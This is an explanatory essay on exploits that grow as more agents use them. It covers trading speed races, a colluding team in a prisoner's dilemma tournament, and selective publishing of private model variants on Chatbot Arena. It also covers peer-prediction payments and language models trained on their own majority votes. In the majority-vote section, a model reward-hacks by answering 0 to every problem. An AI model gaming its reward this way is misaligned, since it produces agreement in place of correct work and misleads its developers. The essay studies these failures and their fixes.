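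Ordinary market data leave out orders that arrived too late, so races between traders are hard to count. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including the failed attempts. The average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British firms, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money when valued one second later. But races made up 22% of trading volume in these companies, and Aquilina and colleagues estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in races across the world's stock markets, a large extrapolation from nine weeks on one exchange.

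Other investors pay for the races because a firm that posts offers to buy and sell sometimes loses to a faster trader, and it widens the gap between its two prices to make up for this. Racing profits equalled 0.0053% of the value of trading outside races, while investors paid an average of just over 0.03% for this gap and related costs. Ending the races would cut that cost by about 17%.

The twenty users of the pool spend the whole prize, but it is less clear whether the racers have spent all of theirs on speed. Six firms won 82% of the races, so some may be keeping a good part of the prize. The exchange's messages don't record what any of them spent.

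Budish and his coauthors proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and execute them together at a single price. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. Otherwise its rivals' orders would reach the same auction, and the firms would have to outbid one another for any offer still at the old price. Most of the gain would then go to whoever had posted the offer.

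### The Southampton team's 112 entries

Each additional racer in the speed race lowers the reward the others can expect, but extra entries in a tournament can raise it if they all work for the same leader.

A well-known case is the pair of computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran using the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the basic game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. In the iterated version, the same two players repeat the game for many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. A program called tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both tournaments.

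Graham Kendall, of the University of Nottingham, organised a 20th-anniversary tournament in 2004 with 223 entries. Each entry played all the others, and the highest total score won. One league added noise, which occasionally turned a player's move into its opposite. Unlike Axelrod, the organisers invited researchers to submit more than one program.

A team from the University of Southampton submitted 112. Members of that team described the method in Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. The entries formed four groups of 28, each built around a leader. They could communicate only through their moves, so each began every game with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections and checked whether its opponent's opening matched one of the team's codes. Leaders and helpers had different codes. What followed depended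 on who had met:

- If a helper met its leader, the helper kept cooperating and the leader kept defecting, so the leader scored 5 a round and the helper 0.
- Two helpers cooperated and scored 3 each.
- A helper that met an outsider always defected, which held the outsider to 1 a round at most.
- A leader that met an outsider played tit for tat, or a second strategy that the team was also trying out.

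Noise could stop players from recognising each other's codes. If each move has a 10% chance of going wrong, two players that each open with seven moves will both make them without an error only 23% of the time. The Southampton entries used an error-correcting code, in which seven moves carry a four-move message and the receiver can correct one wrong move. This raised the chance that both players recognised each other to 72%.

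Southampton entries took the top three places in the league without noise. Slany and Kienreich, who had entered a rival team, report in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the winner scored 117,057 points, 16% more than the best outsider. Rogers and colleagues, who focused mainly on the noisy league, give a margin of 13%. Grossman (2004) reports in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* that many of the helpers finished at the bottom of the table, which didn't matter to the people who had submitted them because they needed only one winner.

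Kendall told Grossman that the rules did not forbid this. Whether the method was a reward exploit depends on what the organisers meant to reward. If they meant to reward skill at playing against strangers, the method seems to fit the definition, because the leader owed its victory to its helpers.

### How the result depended on the number of entries

Rogers and colleagues later ran simulated tournaments with one leader, one to four helpers and 18 other players. One move in ten went wrong, and the team used a stronger code. The leader played tit for tat against outsiders, so comparing it with an ordinary tit-for-tat entry shows what the helpers added.

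| Team size | Team's share of players | Leader's score per round | Best outsider | Ordinary tit for tat | Tournaments won by the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2.344 | 2.347 | 2.207 | 48% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.427 | 2.298 | 2.168 | 86% |
| 4 | 18% | 2.503 | 2.256 | 2.133 | 92% |
| 5 | 22% | 2.568 | 2.218 | 2.103 | 96% |

The leader's advantage over ordinary tit for tat grew from 0.137 points a round to 0.465 as the team grew from two players to five. About two thirds of the increase came from the leader scoring more, and the rest from tit for tat scoring less. This exploit is self-reinforcing. A team of between 10% and 14% of the players was enough for the leader to overtake the best outsider on average. A member of the Southampton team told Grossman that "we would have won with around 20". Twenty entries alongside the 111 from other people would have been about 15% of the field.

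Slany and Kienreich worked out simpler cases by hand, ignoring the opening moves. Take a group without a leader, whose members cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. The outsiders cooperate among themselves and defect against the group. If the group is a share x of all players, a member averages 3x + (1 − x) a round and an outsider 3(1 − x) + x. The difference is

D(x) = 4x − 2,

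so the tipping share is one half. A leader with obedient helpers does much better. It scores 5 against each helper and 3 against each outsider, which puts it 4x ahead of an outsider. There is no tipping share, just as for green-beard genes whose carriers help only one another. A less skilful leader that averages 2.5 against outsiders instead of 3 has an advantage of 4.5x − 0.5, and needs helpers to make up 11% of the field.

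Slany and Kienreich had wanted to test this on a larger scale and submitted a strategy with more than 10,000 named clones as helpers, but the organisers admitted only one. Over 200 rounds, each extra clone would have given its leader 1,000 points and every outsider 200. They estimate that with 100 more clones, their best entry would have scored 196,291 against 137,057 for the Southampton winner. By the same arithmetic, 26 more clones would have been enough to overtake it.

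Extra helpers benefit only their own leader, so rival teams still compete for one prize. In 2005 many more researchers entered teams, and the organisers limited each institution to 20 entries. Southampton won the noisy league again, but its margin over the next competitor fell from 13% to 5%. Imitation may explain the drop, but the limit on entries also changed that year. Slany and Kienreich's team won the league without noise.

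Changing the format doesn't necessarily help either. One proposal was to repeat the tournament and remove the lowest scorer each time, which should eliminate the helpers. But in the noisy simulations, helpers outscored most outsiders because they could cooperate with one another despite the noise. When Rogers and colleagues removed the player with the lowest total score so far, the outsiders were eliminated first, and a team of three won every tournament. Removing the player with the lowest score in the latest round reduced the same team's wins from 86% to 49%, mainly because single rounds depend more on luck.

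A limit on entries works only if the organisers know who submitted each one. Slany and Kienreich entered some of their 2004 helpers under the name of an invented Romanian student, and the organisers apparently didn't notice. Slany and Kienreich also proved that, under their own simple definition of collusion, no program can decide in every case whether two strategies are colluding, even given the source code.

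### Private variants on an AI leaderboard

AI developers can also enter many candidates in the same ranking. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users two answers from anonymous models and asks which is better. It calculates each model's score from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these comparisons and found that the leaderboard let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and none from academic laboratories. Most of its authors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

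Testing many versions raises the best score even if all the versions are identical, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same Cohere model without telling the organisers. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. A company that could choose to publish only the higher score would benefit from that luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

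A margin of 20 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. If errors follow a bell curve, the best of two identical copies should score about 6 points above their true level on average, the best of ten about 15 and the best of 27 about 20. Each further copy adds less than the one before. Versions that differ in ability would add more, though part of that gain might come from choosing a better model. Singh and colleagues also simulated this but report inconsistent results, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

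Private versions don't support one another as the Southampton helpers did. If every company tested 27 identical copies, all scores would rise by about 20 points and the ranking would stay the same. A company that went back to submitting one copy would still fall about 20 points behind. The exploit is neutral when measured in points, because it adds the same amount however many companies use it, and it should spread to every company that is allowed to use it.

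Extra versions may also help a company by collecting more of users' questions. When Singh and colleagues went from one version to three, the share of prompts they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also increased the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. More versions could therefore bring in more data, which could raise a model's rank. However, the experiments tested these two steps separately and did not use the private data that the largest companies hold.

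Coordinated voting could also move a model up the rankings. Suppose a model has won 1,500 of 3,000 comparisons against equally strong opponents. About 180 additional wins from friendly voters would raise its score by 20 points on the usual rating scale, the same gain as from testing 27 identical copies. The voters would first have to recognise the model from its anonymous answers, a problem the Southampton team solved with opening moves. The next 180 votes would add slightly less than the first, so such a campaign has no tipping share when measured in points, although a small gain can lift a model past several close rivals.

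Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. With three identical copies, the average gain from luck would be about 8 points instead of 20. But a company could test three versions one month and three more the next, so the limit would do little unless the leaderboard also published every score.

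## Rewards set by majority vote

Unlike a contest, a majority vote rewards an agent for agreeing with the others. Some developers train language models on votes because a vote doesn't require an answer key.

The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. For each question, a program finds the most common final answer among the model's rollouts and gives a reward of 1 to the rollouts with that answer and 0 to the others. GRPO then adjusts the model as usual. Each rollout is both a voter and an agent. An exploit here is a wrong answer that wins the vote, and x is the share of rollouts that give it.

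Rewards set by majority vote can work very well, but in some experiments they ruined the model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a TTRL result for the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition maths problems. Before training, the most common of 64 answers was right on 66.4% of the problems. After training without an answer key, it was right on 85.2%.

### The tipping share for a wrong answer

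Suppose a model samples three rollouts, and each gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. A wrong rollout earns 1 if at least one of the other two is also wrong, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)². A right rollout earns 1 if at least one of the other two is right, which has probability 1 − x². The premium for the wrong answer is the difference:

D(x) = [1 − (1 − x)²] − (1 − x²) = 2x − 1.

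The exploit is self-reinforcing, with the same tipping share of one half as in the earlier example of a panel of three.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, worked out how GRPO changes a model under these rewards. They track p, the probability of the right answer, which equals 1 − x here. If all three rollouts agree, their rewards are equal and GRPO changes nothing. If they split two to one, the update moves the log odds of the right answer by √2/3 times the learning rate η, upwards if the majority is right and downwards if it is wrong. A right majority of two has probability 3p²(1 − p), and a wrong majority of two has probability 3p(1 − p)². The difference between these is 3p(1 − p)(2p − 1), so the log odds change at an average rate of η√2·p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Converting log odds into a probability multiplies the rate by p(1 − p) again:

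dp/dt = η√2·p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1).

At p = 0.4, 28.8% of groups split in favour of the right answer and 43.2% split against it, so p falls at a rate of about 0.016η. At p = 0.6, it rises at the same rate. At every share, p moves in the same direction under GRPO as under the replicator equation, and only the speed differs. Yang and colleagues proved that for any odd number of rollouts from three upwards, p goes to 0 if it starts below one half and to 1 if it starts above. Sampling more rollouts therefore doesn't move the tipping share.

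The figure of one half applies only when there is a single wrong answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the right answer will usually win the vote. On average, the answer that starts out most common gains on all the others, even without a majority.

### Chance in the first few votes

The equation describes the average change, but an unlucky series of votes can put a less common answer ahead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens. It counts a question as locked in when one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 questions that locked in later switched to another answer.

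If two answers start close together, chance decides which of them leads after the first few groups of rollouts, and the reward then widens the lead. When each answer has its own parameter and the steps are small, the probability that the second most common answer wins is approximately

1 − Φ(g / (σ√η)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, g is the logarithm of the ratio between the two starting probabilities, η is the effective step size and σ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes. If g is half as large as σ√η, the second answer wins about 31% of the time. If g is twice as large, it wins about 2% of the time. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter doubles g/(σ√η), so careful training makes the early leader more likely to win, even if it is wrong. In 113 of the 500 questions that Hwang and colleagues used with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model's favourite answer was wrong and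 its second choice was right.

Real networks are more complicated because all the answers depend on the same parameters. As the unpopular answers lose probability, they also lower the probability of whichever of the two leading answers shares more parameters with them. This moves the tipping point away from an even split, and the second most likely answer can even be the favourite to win. To fit the results of real training, the simple formula would need a step size 12 to 40 times too large.

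Hwang and colleagues therefore measured the connections between answers before training and used them in a simulation. They fixed the simulation's predictions before training three models. It predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards, which is strong evidence that the start of training largely determines the result. However, the simulation's probabilities were less reliable than its rankings. All the questions were also multiple choice, answered with a single letter, so long written reasoning might behave differently.

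### Models that collapse onto one answer

A model can also earn rewards by giving the same answer to different questions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-3B on science problems. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. In one rollout, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but still answered 0. All the rollouts agreed, so each earned the full reward of 1. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every maths problem.

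A vote makes this state harder to leave than a fixed check would, because a fixed check would still have rewarded a right answer. Under the vote, a rollout that gave 68.4 as its final answer would have been in the minority and earned no reward, and training would have pushed the model back towards answering 0.

Of the models that Rahman and colleagues tested without extra preparation, only those with specialised mathematical training improved when majority vote set their rewards. A small Llama model also improved this way if the team first trained it on worked-out reasoning, and it improved more if they trained it on a large amount of mathematical text before that.

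A model can make real progress before it collapses. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), models trained on their own majority votes reached about twice their original accuracy on new problems, but longer training could destroy the gain. Stopping at the right time preserved it. To know when to stop, the developer needs a small set of problems whose answers are known independently of the vote.

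When the true answers aren't known, rapidly growing agreement among rollouts may be a warning sign. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, and measured the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer. This share rose much faster when votes set the reward than when the true answers did, and accuracy levelled off soon after the share reached its limit. They then gave less weight to problems on which the rollouts produced very few different answers, and improved the voting rule. Together, the two changes raised accuracy only from 22.1% to 23.5%, compared with 62.7% from training on the true answers to the same problems.

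### Why unrelated errors cancel out

If training only shifted the model's answers to each question towards the most common one, single answers could become at most as accurate as the original vote. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of answering correctly on each of 60 questions and a 0.4 chance on each of another 40. Its average accuracy is 52%, and after training it would be right on the 60 and wrong on the 40, which gives 60%, the same as the original vote. But TTRL raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B above that of its original vote, so some of the wrong majorities must have become correct.

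Wilson and colleagues argue that training on other questions can make right answers to a question more likely even when the majority vote on it is wrong. Each question contributes a gradient, the change to the parameters that would best increase its own reward, and training adds up the gradients of a whole batch. Nearly all of the change in the model's answers to a question came from the other questions in the batch. The question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in Qwen3 models with batches of 64 to 128 questions, and 0.83% in a Llama model with batches of 64. In one batch of 256, the most common answer was wrong on 76 of the questions they analysed. They estimate that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those.

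Wrong votes do little damage in a large batch as long as their effects point in unrelated directions. Suppose each of 100 questions pushes the parameters by 1 in a shared useful direction and by 3 in its own harmful direction. The useful pushes add up to 100. The harmful ones mostly cancel and total about 30, because the sum of unrelated pushes grows only with the square root of their number. If all the harmful pushes had the same direction, they would add up to 300 and outweigh the useful ones.

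Wilson and colleagues measured how closely the gradients' directions matched by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Qwen3-4B-Base, when the most common answer was right, the gradients of two different questions had an average cosine of 0.022 with rewards from an answer key. This small similarity is enough for the shared direction to dominate in batches of more than about 50 questions. The errors introduced by voting had an average cosine of 0.0004, about the same as for gradients from a random reward. Across five models, the average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the one from an answer key, within the margin of error.

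One experiment separated the number of errors from their structure by reversing some of the correct rewards for rollouts of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The reversed rewards were chosen at random in one version, and in the other they were those of the longest correct and shortest incorrect rollouts, so every question had the same bias toward shorter rollouts. The table gives the estimated cosine between the resulting average update and the correct one.

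| Rewards reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 come from sampling error, and the estimate for 30% random reversals is especially rough. Random reversals shrink the average update, to 40% of its original size if 30% of the rewards are wrong, but they don't change its direction. With the length rule, having about 30% of the rewards wrong was enough to turn training against the right answers.

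Rahman and colleagues tested wrong labels differently, by replacing the right answer to some questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. But Llama models, and Qwen models on puzzles about graphs, did noticeably worse once half the labels were wrong.

Even when the updates point the same way, voting doesn't fully replace an answer key. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward. On the 500 competition problems, the accuracy of the most common answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with the key. Voting corrected the most common answer on 13 of 66 hard problems where it had originally been wrong, about three times as many as chance would produce. But the gap between the voting reward and true accuracy widened from 9 to 15 percentage points, while it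 hardly changed in the run with the answer key.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that these training runs were short and used only one model, from the Qwen family, whose members can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Even when the directions match at each step, the final models may differ. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors from voting added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where many questions share a misconception, or where the same questions repeat so often that their errors accumulate.

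### From single questions to a shared habit

The tipping share of one half is compatible with the cancelling of errors because they describe different parts of training. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, training on that question pushes the model further towards the wrong answer, as Yang and colleagues calculated. But in a large and varied batch, that push is less than 1% of the total effect on the model's answer to the question, and the rest, which comes from the other questions, may well move it towards the right answer.

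A question's own effect on the model matters more when training repeats that question. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions at each of 20 steps, from a collection of about 29,000, so few questions could have come up more than once. Rahman and colleagues used 64 at each step from a set of 1,024, so by step 846 the model had seen each question about 53 times. Errors that look unrelated within one batch can still add up if the model keeps making them on the same questions.

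Answering 0 is a habit that works on every question, unlike a mistake in one calculation. In this it resembles the shared bias towards certain lengths in the reversal test. A change that makes 0 more likely on one question probably makes it more likely on others too, so there may be a tipping share for the whole training set as well as for each question. Once 0 wins the vote on enough questions, the combined updates from those questions would make 0 more likely on the rest, until it wins there too. This is a guess at how Qwen2.5-3B collapsed, since Rahman and colleagues did not trace the early spread of the habit.

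Hwang and colleagues showed that training on several questions together can change the results on each. When they trained on sets of 64 questions, the answer that started out ahead won on 68% of the questions, compared with the 83% they calculated for questions trained on alone. Training on questions together also made some answer letters more common across questions, which closely matched their simulation. The influence of other questions can therefore overturn either a wrong majority or a right one.

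### Two models that supervise each other

Yang and colleagues tried to weaken the feedback by using a different model's answers for the vote. In their method, Co-RL, two models that share no parameters answer the same questions. Model A's rollouts earn 1 for matching the most common answer among model B's, and B's rollouts earn 1 for matching A's. If B's most common answer is right, A moves towards it even if almost all of A's own rollouts are wrong.

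Let p_A and p_B be the two models' probabilities of giving the right answer. If both learn at the same rate and there is one wrong answer, both end up right when

p_A + p_B > 1,

and both end up wrong when the sum is below 1. The tipping share is still one half, but it now applies to the average of the two models.

If p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.2, with three rollouts each, p_B at first rises almost four times as fast as p_A falls. This is partly because A's majority is right more reliably than B's is wrong, and partly because a nearly certain model changes slowly. When p_B reaches 0.5, p_A has fallen only to about 0.86. From then on, both majorities are usually right, and both values rise towards 1.

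Yang and colleagues imagine that A and B have these probabilities on half the questions and swap them on the other half. Each model starts with an average accuracy of 55%. If each trained on its own votes, it would end up right only on the half where it started at 0.9, so its accuracy would fall to 50%. If they supervised each other instead, both would reach 100%.

The same arrangement can make slightly weaker models worse. If the 0.9 is lowered to 0.7, each model starts with an average accuracy of 45%, and training alone would still raise it to 50%. But the two models' accuracies now sum to 0.9 on every question, so both fall to zero if they supervise each other. The table compares the results on single questions.

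| p_A and p_B at the start | Sum | Each model alone | Supervising each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | Both right | Both right |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 1.1 | A right, B wrong | Both right |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.9 | A right, B wrong | Both wrong |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.7 | Both wrong | Both wrong |

The method worked well in the experiments. Yang and colleagues paired a Qwen model with a Llama model of similar size and trained both on maths problems without an answer key. One model in each pair saw reworded versions of the problems, to make the two less alike. The next table gives average accuracy on seven tests of maths, coding and science.

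| Model | Before training | Own votes | Partner's votes | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Training on a partner's votes raised accuracy by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points and worked slightly better than training on an answer key. Its advantage over training on a model's own votes was larger late in training. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed when it trained on its own votes, and Llama-3.1-8B declined steadily. On competition maths, both finished about 22 points behind the versions trained on each other's votes.

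Training with a weaker partner can also help. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when it trained together with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B, but only 55.8% when the smaller model supplied the votes without learning. With Llama-3.1-8B, which was also weaker before training, it reached 58.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the two families making different mistakes.

At the end of training, the two models' majority votes agreed on 79.8% of questions when they were copies of the same model, and on 68.4% when they came from different families. Rewording the problems for one of the two models lowered agreement to 60.4%. A model that trains on its own votes is its own supervisor, so agreement is always 100%. Across 12 training runs, lower agreement was correlated with larger gains over training on a model's own votes, with a correlation of 0.88.

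Shared errors are less likely when the votes come from different models. Before training, two samples from Qwen2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer on 5.2% of 500 maths problems, compared with 1.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But a shared error can still persist through training. If both models almost always give the same wrong answer to a problem, each model's votes reward the other for giving it, and a rollout that happens to be right gets no reward.

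## Paying reporters for agreeing with each other

Online courses often ask students to grade one another's essays because the staff can't read them all. A student can save effort by reporting a grade without reading the essay. Peer prediction is a way to reward such reporters, with money or marks, when nobody has a correct answer to check their reports against. It compares each report with other people's reports about the same thing. Majority voting among one model's rollouts is similar, but peer prediction is meant for separate agents who have private information and can report strategically.

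The simplest version, called output agreement, pays two people if their reports match. It can reward lying even when everyone else is honest. If nine in ten guests like a restaurant, a guest who had a bad meal should still expect the next report to be good, so claiming to have liked the meal pays more on average. To fix this, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. It pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's, given what the payer already knows about how people's opinions are related. Honesty then pays best for each person as long as the others are honest. But Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that other stable outcomes typically pay more, including ones where everybody gives the same answer regardless of what they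 saw.

### The tipping share for an empty report

Suppose each agent who reads an essay finds its quality High or Low with equal chance, two agents' impressions of the same essay match 70% of the time, and a matching report pays 1. If everyone is honest, each earns 0.7 on average. Now let a share x of the agents always say High without reading. Such an agent is certain to match another of its kind and matches an honest agent half the time, so it earns 0.5 + 0.5x. An honest agent earns 0.7 − 0.2x, because it matches other honest agents 70% of the time and the rest only half the time. The premium for always saying High is

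D(x) = −0.2 + 0.7x,

which makes the exploit self-reinforcing, with a tipping share of about 0.29. That is well below one half because the empty reports agree with one another perfectly and the honest ones don't. Effort lowers it further. If reading an essay costs the agent 0.1, the tipping share falls to about 14%, and if it costs more than 0.2, the exploit pays from the first user.

Kong and colleagues showed that when there are two possible answers, carefully chosen payments can make honesty the best-paid stable outcome. The other stable outcomes remain, though they pay less. If all the agents said High, they would earn less than if they were all honest, but an agent who started reading while the others kept saying High would earn even less.

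### Which starting populations end in honesty

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, applied the replicator equation to several payment rules. They considered populations made up of honest agents, agents who always give one answer and agents who always give the other. For each rule, they worked out which starting mixtures lead to a fully honest population. Under rules that base payment on one task at a time, only a small part of the possible mixtures did. Under output agreement, populations that began at least half honest could still end up giving a single answer.

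In the worked example, half the agents are honest, 40% always say High and 10% always say Low. Always saying High earns 0.65 and honest reporting earns 0.60, so always saying High spreads. If the other half had split evenly between High and Low, each empty report would have earned only 0.5, and honest reporting would have earned more. The danger therefore comes from one empty report becoming more common than the other.

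The problem is worse if agents see more than High or Low. A reader usually has a finer impression of an essay and has to decide where High begins. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models the impression as a number that varies around an average of 0, with roughly half of the variation shared between readers and half personal. Suppose the teacher asks for High above 0.1. A student whose impression is 0.11 should report High, but expects other readers' impressions to be nearer the average, and gives another reader only a 48% chance of being above 0.1. Reporting Low therefore pays better. Once students just above the line do this, the line moves up, perhaps to 0.13, and students just above the new line have the same reason to report Low. The line keeps rising until everyone reports Low about every essay.

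A line below 0 drifts the other way, until everyone reports High. A line at exactly 0 can stay there, but any small error starts the drift. In the two-signal example, an honest population can tolerate up to 29% of agents always saying High, but here it has no such margin.

### Halloween sweets on Mechanical Turk

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Small groups played a Halloween-themed game for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, the players visited one of two types of house, without knowing which. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one type and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one of the two sweets. A clown then asked all the players which they had got and paid them by comparing their claims. The players couldn't talk to each other, but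 they could see a summary of earlier claims, and the instructions told them they could claim either sweet.

In the first version, players in groups of three earned 1.50 for matching on M&M's, 1.20 for matching on gummy bears, and 0.10 or 0.30 for a mismatch. Each player's bonus in dollars was their average over the game. Honest groups could expect 0.91 a round, while groups that always claimed M&M's got 1.50. The premium for always claiming M&M's is about −0.18 + 0.84x, so the tipping share is 21%. In a group of three, a player who always claims M&M's is half of each other player's possible partners, well above that share, so one such player is enough to tip the group.

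The share of groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while about 5% of groups ended up honest. A second version paid 1.50 for either match, to make it less obvious which answer to settle on. In 36% of those groups, everyone settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Two more versions used groups of four and payments that made unanimous claims either unstable or unprofitable. Few of these groups settled on a fixed pattern of claims, but none became honest.

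In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a fixed 0.90 a round, and two thirds of them told the truth throughout, compared with about 15% in the first version. Paying for agreement seems to have given people a reason to look for answers that paid better than the truth.

The people on fixed pay also couldn't see anyone else's claims, so the difference in that comparison may not be due to pay alone. Kong and colleagues add that reporting a sweet takes almost no effort, and that a real surveyor would encourage people to be honest. Fixed pay might do much worse when honest work is tiring, such as grading essays. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes also mention a more favourable experiment by other researchers, in which payments for agreement encouraged effort and workers didn't seem to coordinate on empty reports. That experiment had many possible answers, which would have made it harder for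 workers to settle on the same one by chance.

### Subtracting agreement on unrelated tasks

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a fix in 2013. It still pays 1 when two agents match on an essay they both read, but it subtracts 1 if one agent's report on a second essay matches the other's report on a third. Agents who say High about everything always match in both comparisons, so the penalty cancels the payment and they earn nothing.

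In the worked example, honest agents match on unrelated essays half the time. Two honest agents therefore earn 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 on average, and any pairing that includes an empty reporter earns 0. Always saying High now has a premium of

D(x) = −0.2(1 − x).

This is negative at every share below 1, so the tipping share disappears. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes likewise found that under the repaired rule, every starting mixture with some honest agents ends in honesty when there are two possible signals and agents' signals tend to match.

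However, the premium shrinks to zero as x approaches 1, and the calculation above leaves out the effort of reading. If reading costs 0.05, the premium becomes −0.15 + 0.2x and the tipping share returns, at 75%. Multiplying the payments by ten raises it to 97.5%. No payment raises it to 100%, because an agent who reads carefully while everyone else says High has nobody to agree with.

The repair also reverses the drift for finer impressions in the model of Frongillo and colleagues, because matching on a rare answer now pays more than matching on a common one. If the line for High has moved up, High is rare, so students near the line go back to reporting it. But the line then settles where half the essays are High, regardless of where the teacher wanted it. A teacher who thinks 90% of the class deserves to pass can't get that result from this rule. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for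 more grades than the teacher needs and combining them afterwards, which allows more choice.

### Coordinated reports that survive

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) set out the conditions for the repair to work in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*. The tasks must look alike beforehand, and the agents must not know which of them the payer will use for the bonus and which for the subtraction. Otherwise two agents could both say High on the bonus essay, give opposite answers on the other two, and collect the full payment of 1. The agents must also care about their reports only because of the payment, so the theory doesn't cover a reviewer who owns shares in the restaurant.

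Even when all this holds, some coordinated strategies remain. Agents could swap the labels, saying Low whenever they mean High. They could also use a cue that takes no effort to observe, for example by reporting High if an essay is longer than average, regardless of its quality. The table gives the premiums in the worked example, ignoring effort and assuming that half the essays are long and that length is unrelated to quality.

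| What a share x of agents does | Premium when paid for matches | Premium after the repair | Tipping share after the repair | Pay after the repair if everyone does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says High | −0.2 + 0.7x | −0.2(1 − x) | None | 0 |
| Swaps the labels | −0.4 + 0.8x | −0.4 + 0.8x | 50% | 0.2 |
| Reports the essay's length | −0.2 + 0.7x | −0.2 + 0.7x | 29% | 0.5 |

Honest agents earn 0.2 if everyone is honest. Swapping labels earns no more and takes just as much work, so Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues reasonably doubt that it matters in practice. Agreeing on the length of the essay is a much bigger problem. Length varies from essay to essay, so agreement about it looks to the payer like agreement about quality. Agreeing on length pays more than twice as much as honesty, and the repair does not change that premium.

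When there are more than two grades, agents can also merge some of them. On a five-point scale, an essay that one grader gives a 1 may well get a 2 from the next. Both graders can then earn more by reporting 1 whenever they think an essay deserves a 1 or a 2. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues fix this with a rule called correlated agreement, which also pays for pairs of different grades that occur together more often than chance. Merging then never earns more than honest reporting, though in about half of 104 real grading questions some merging would earn the same.

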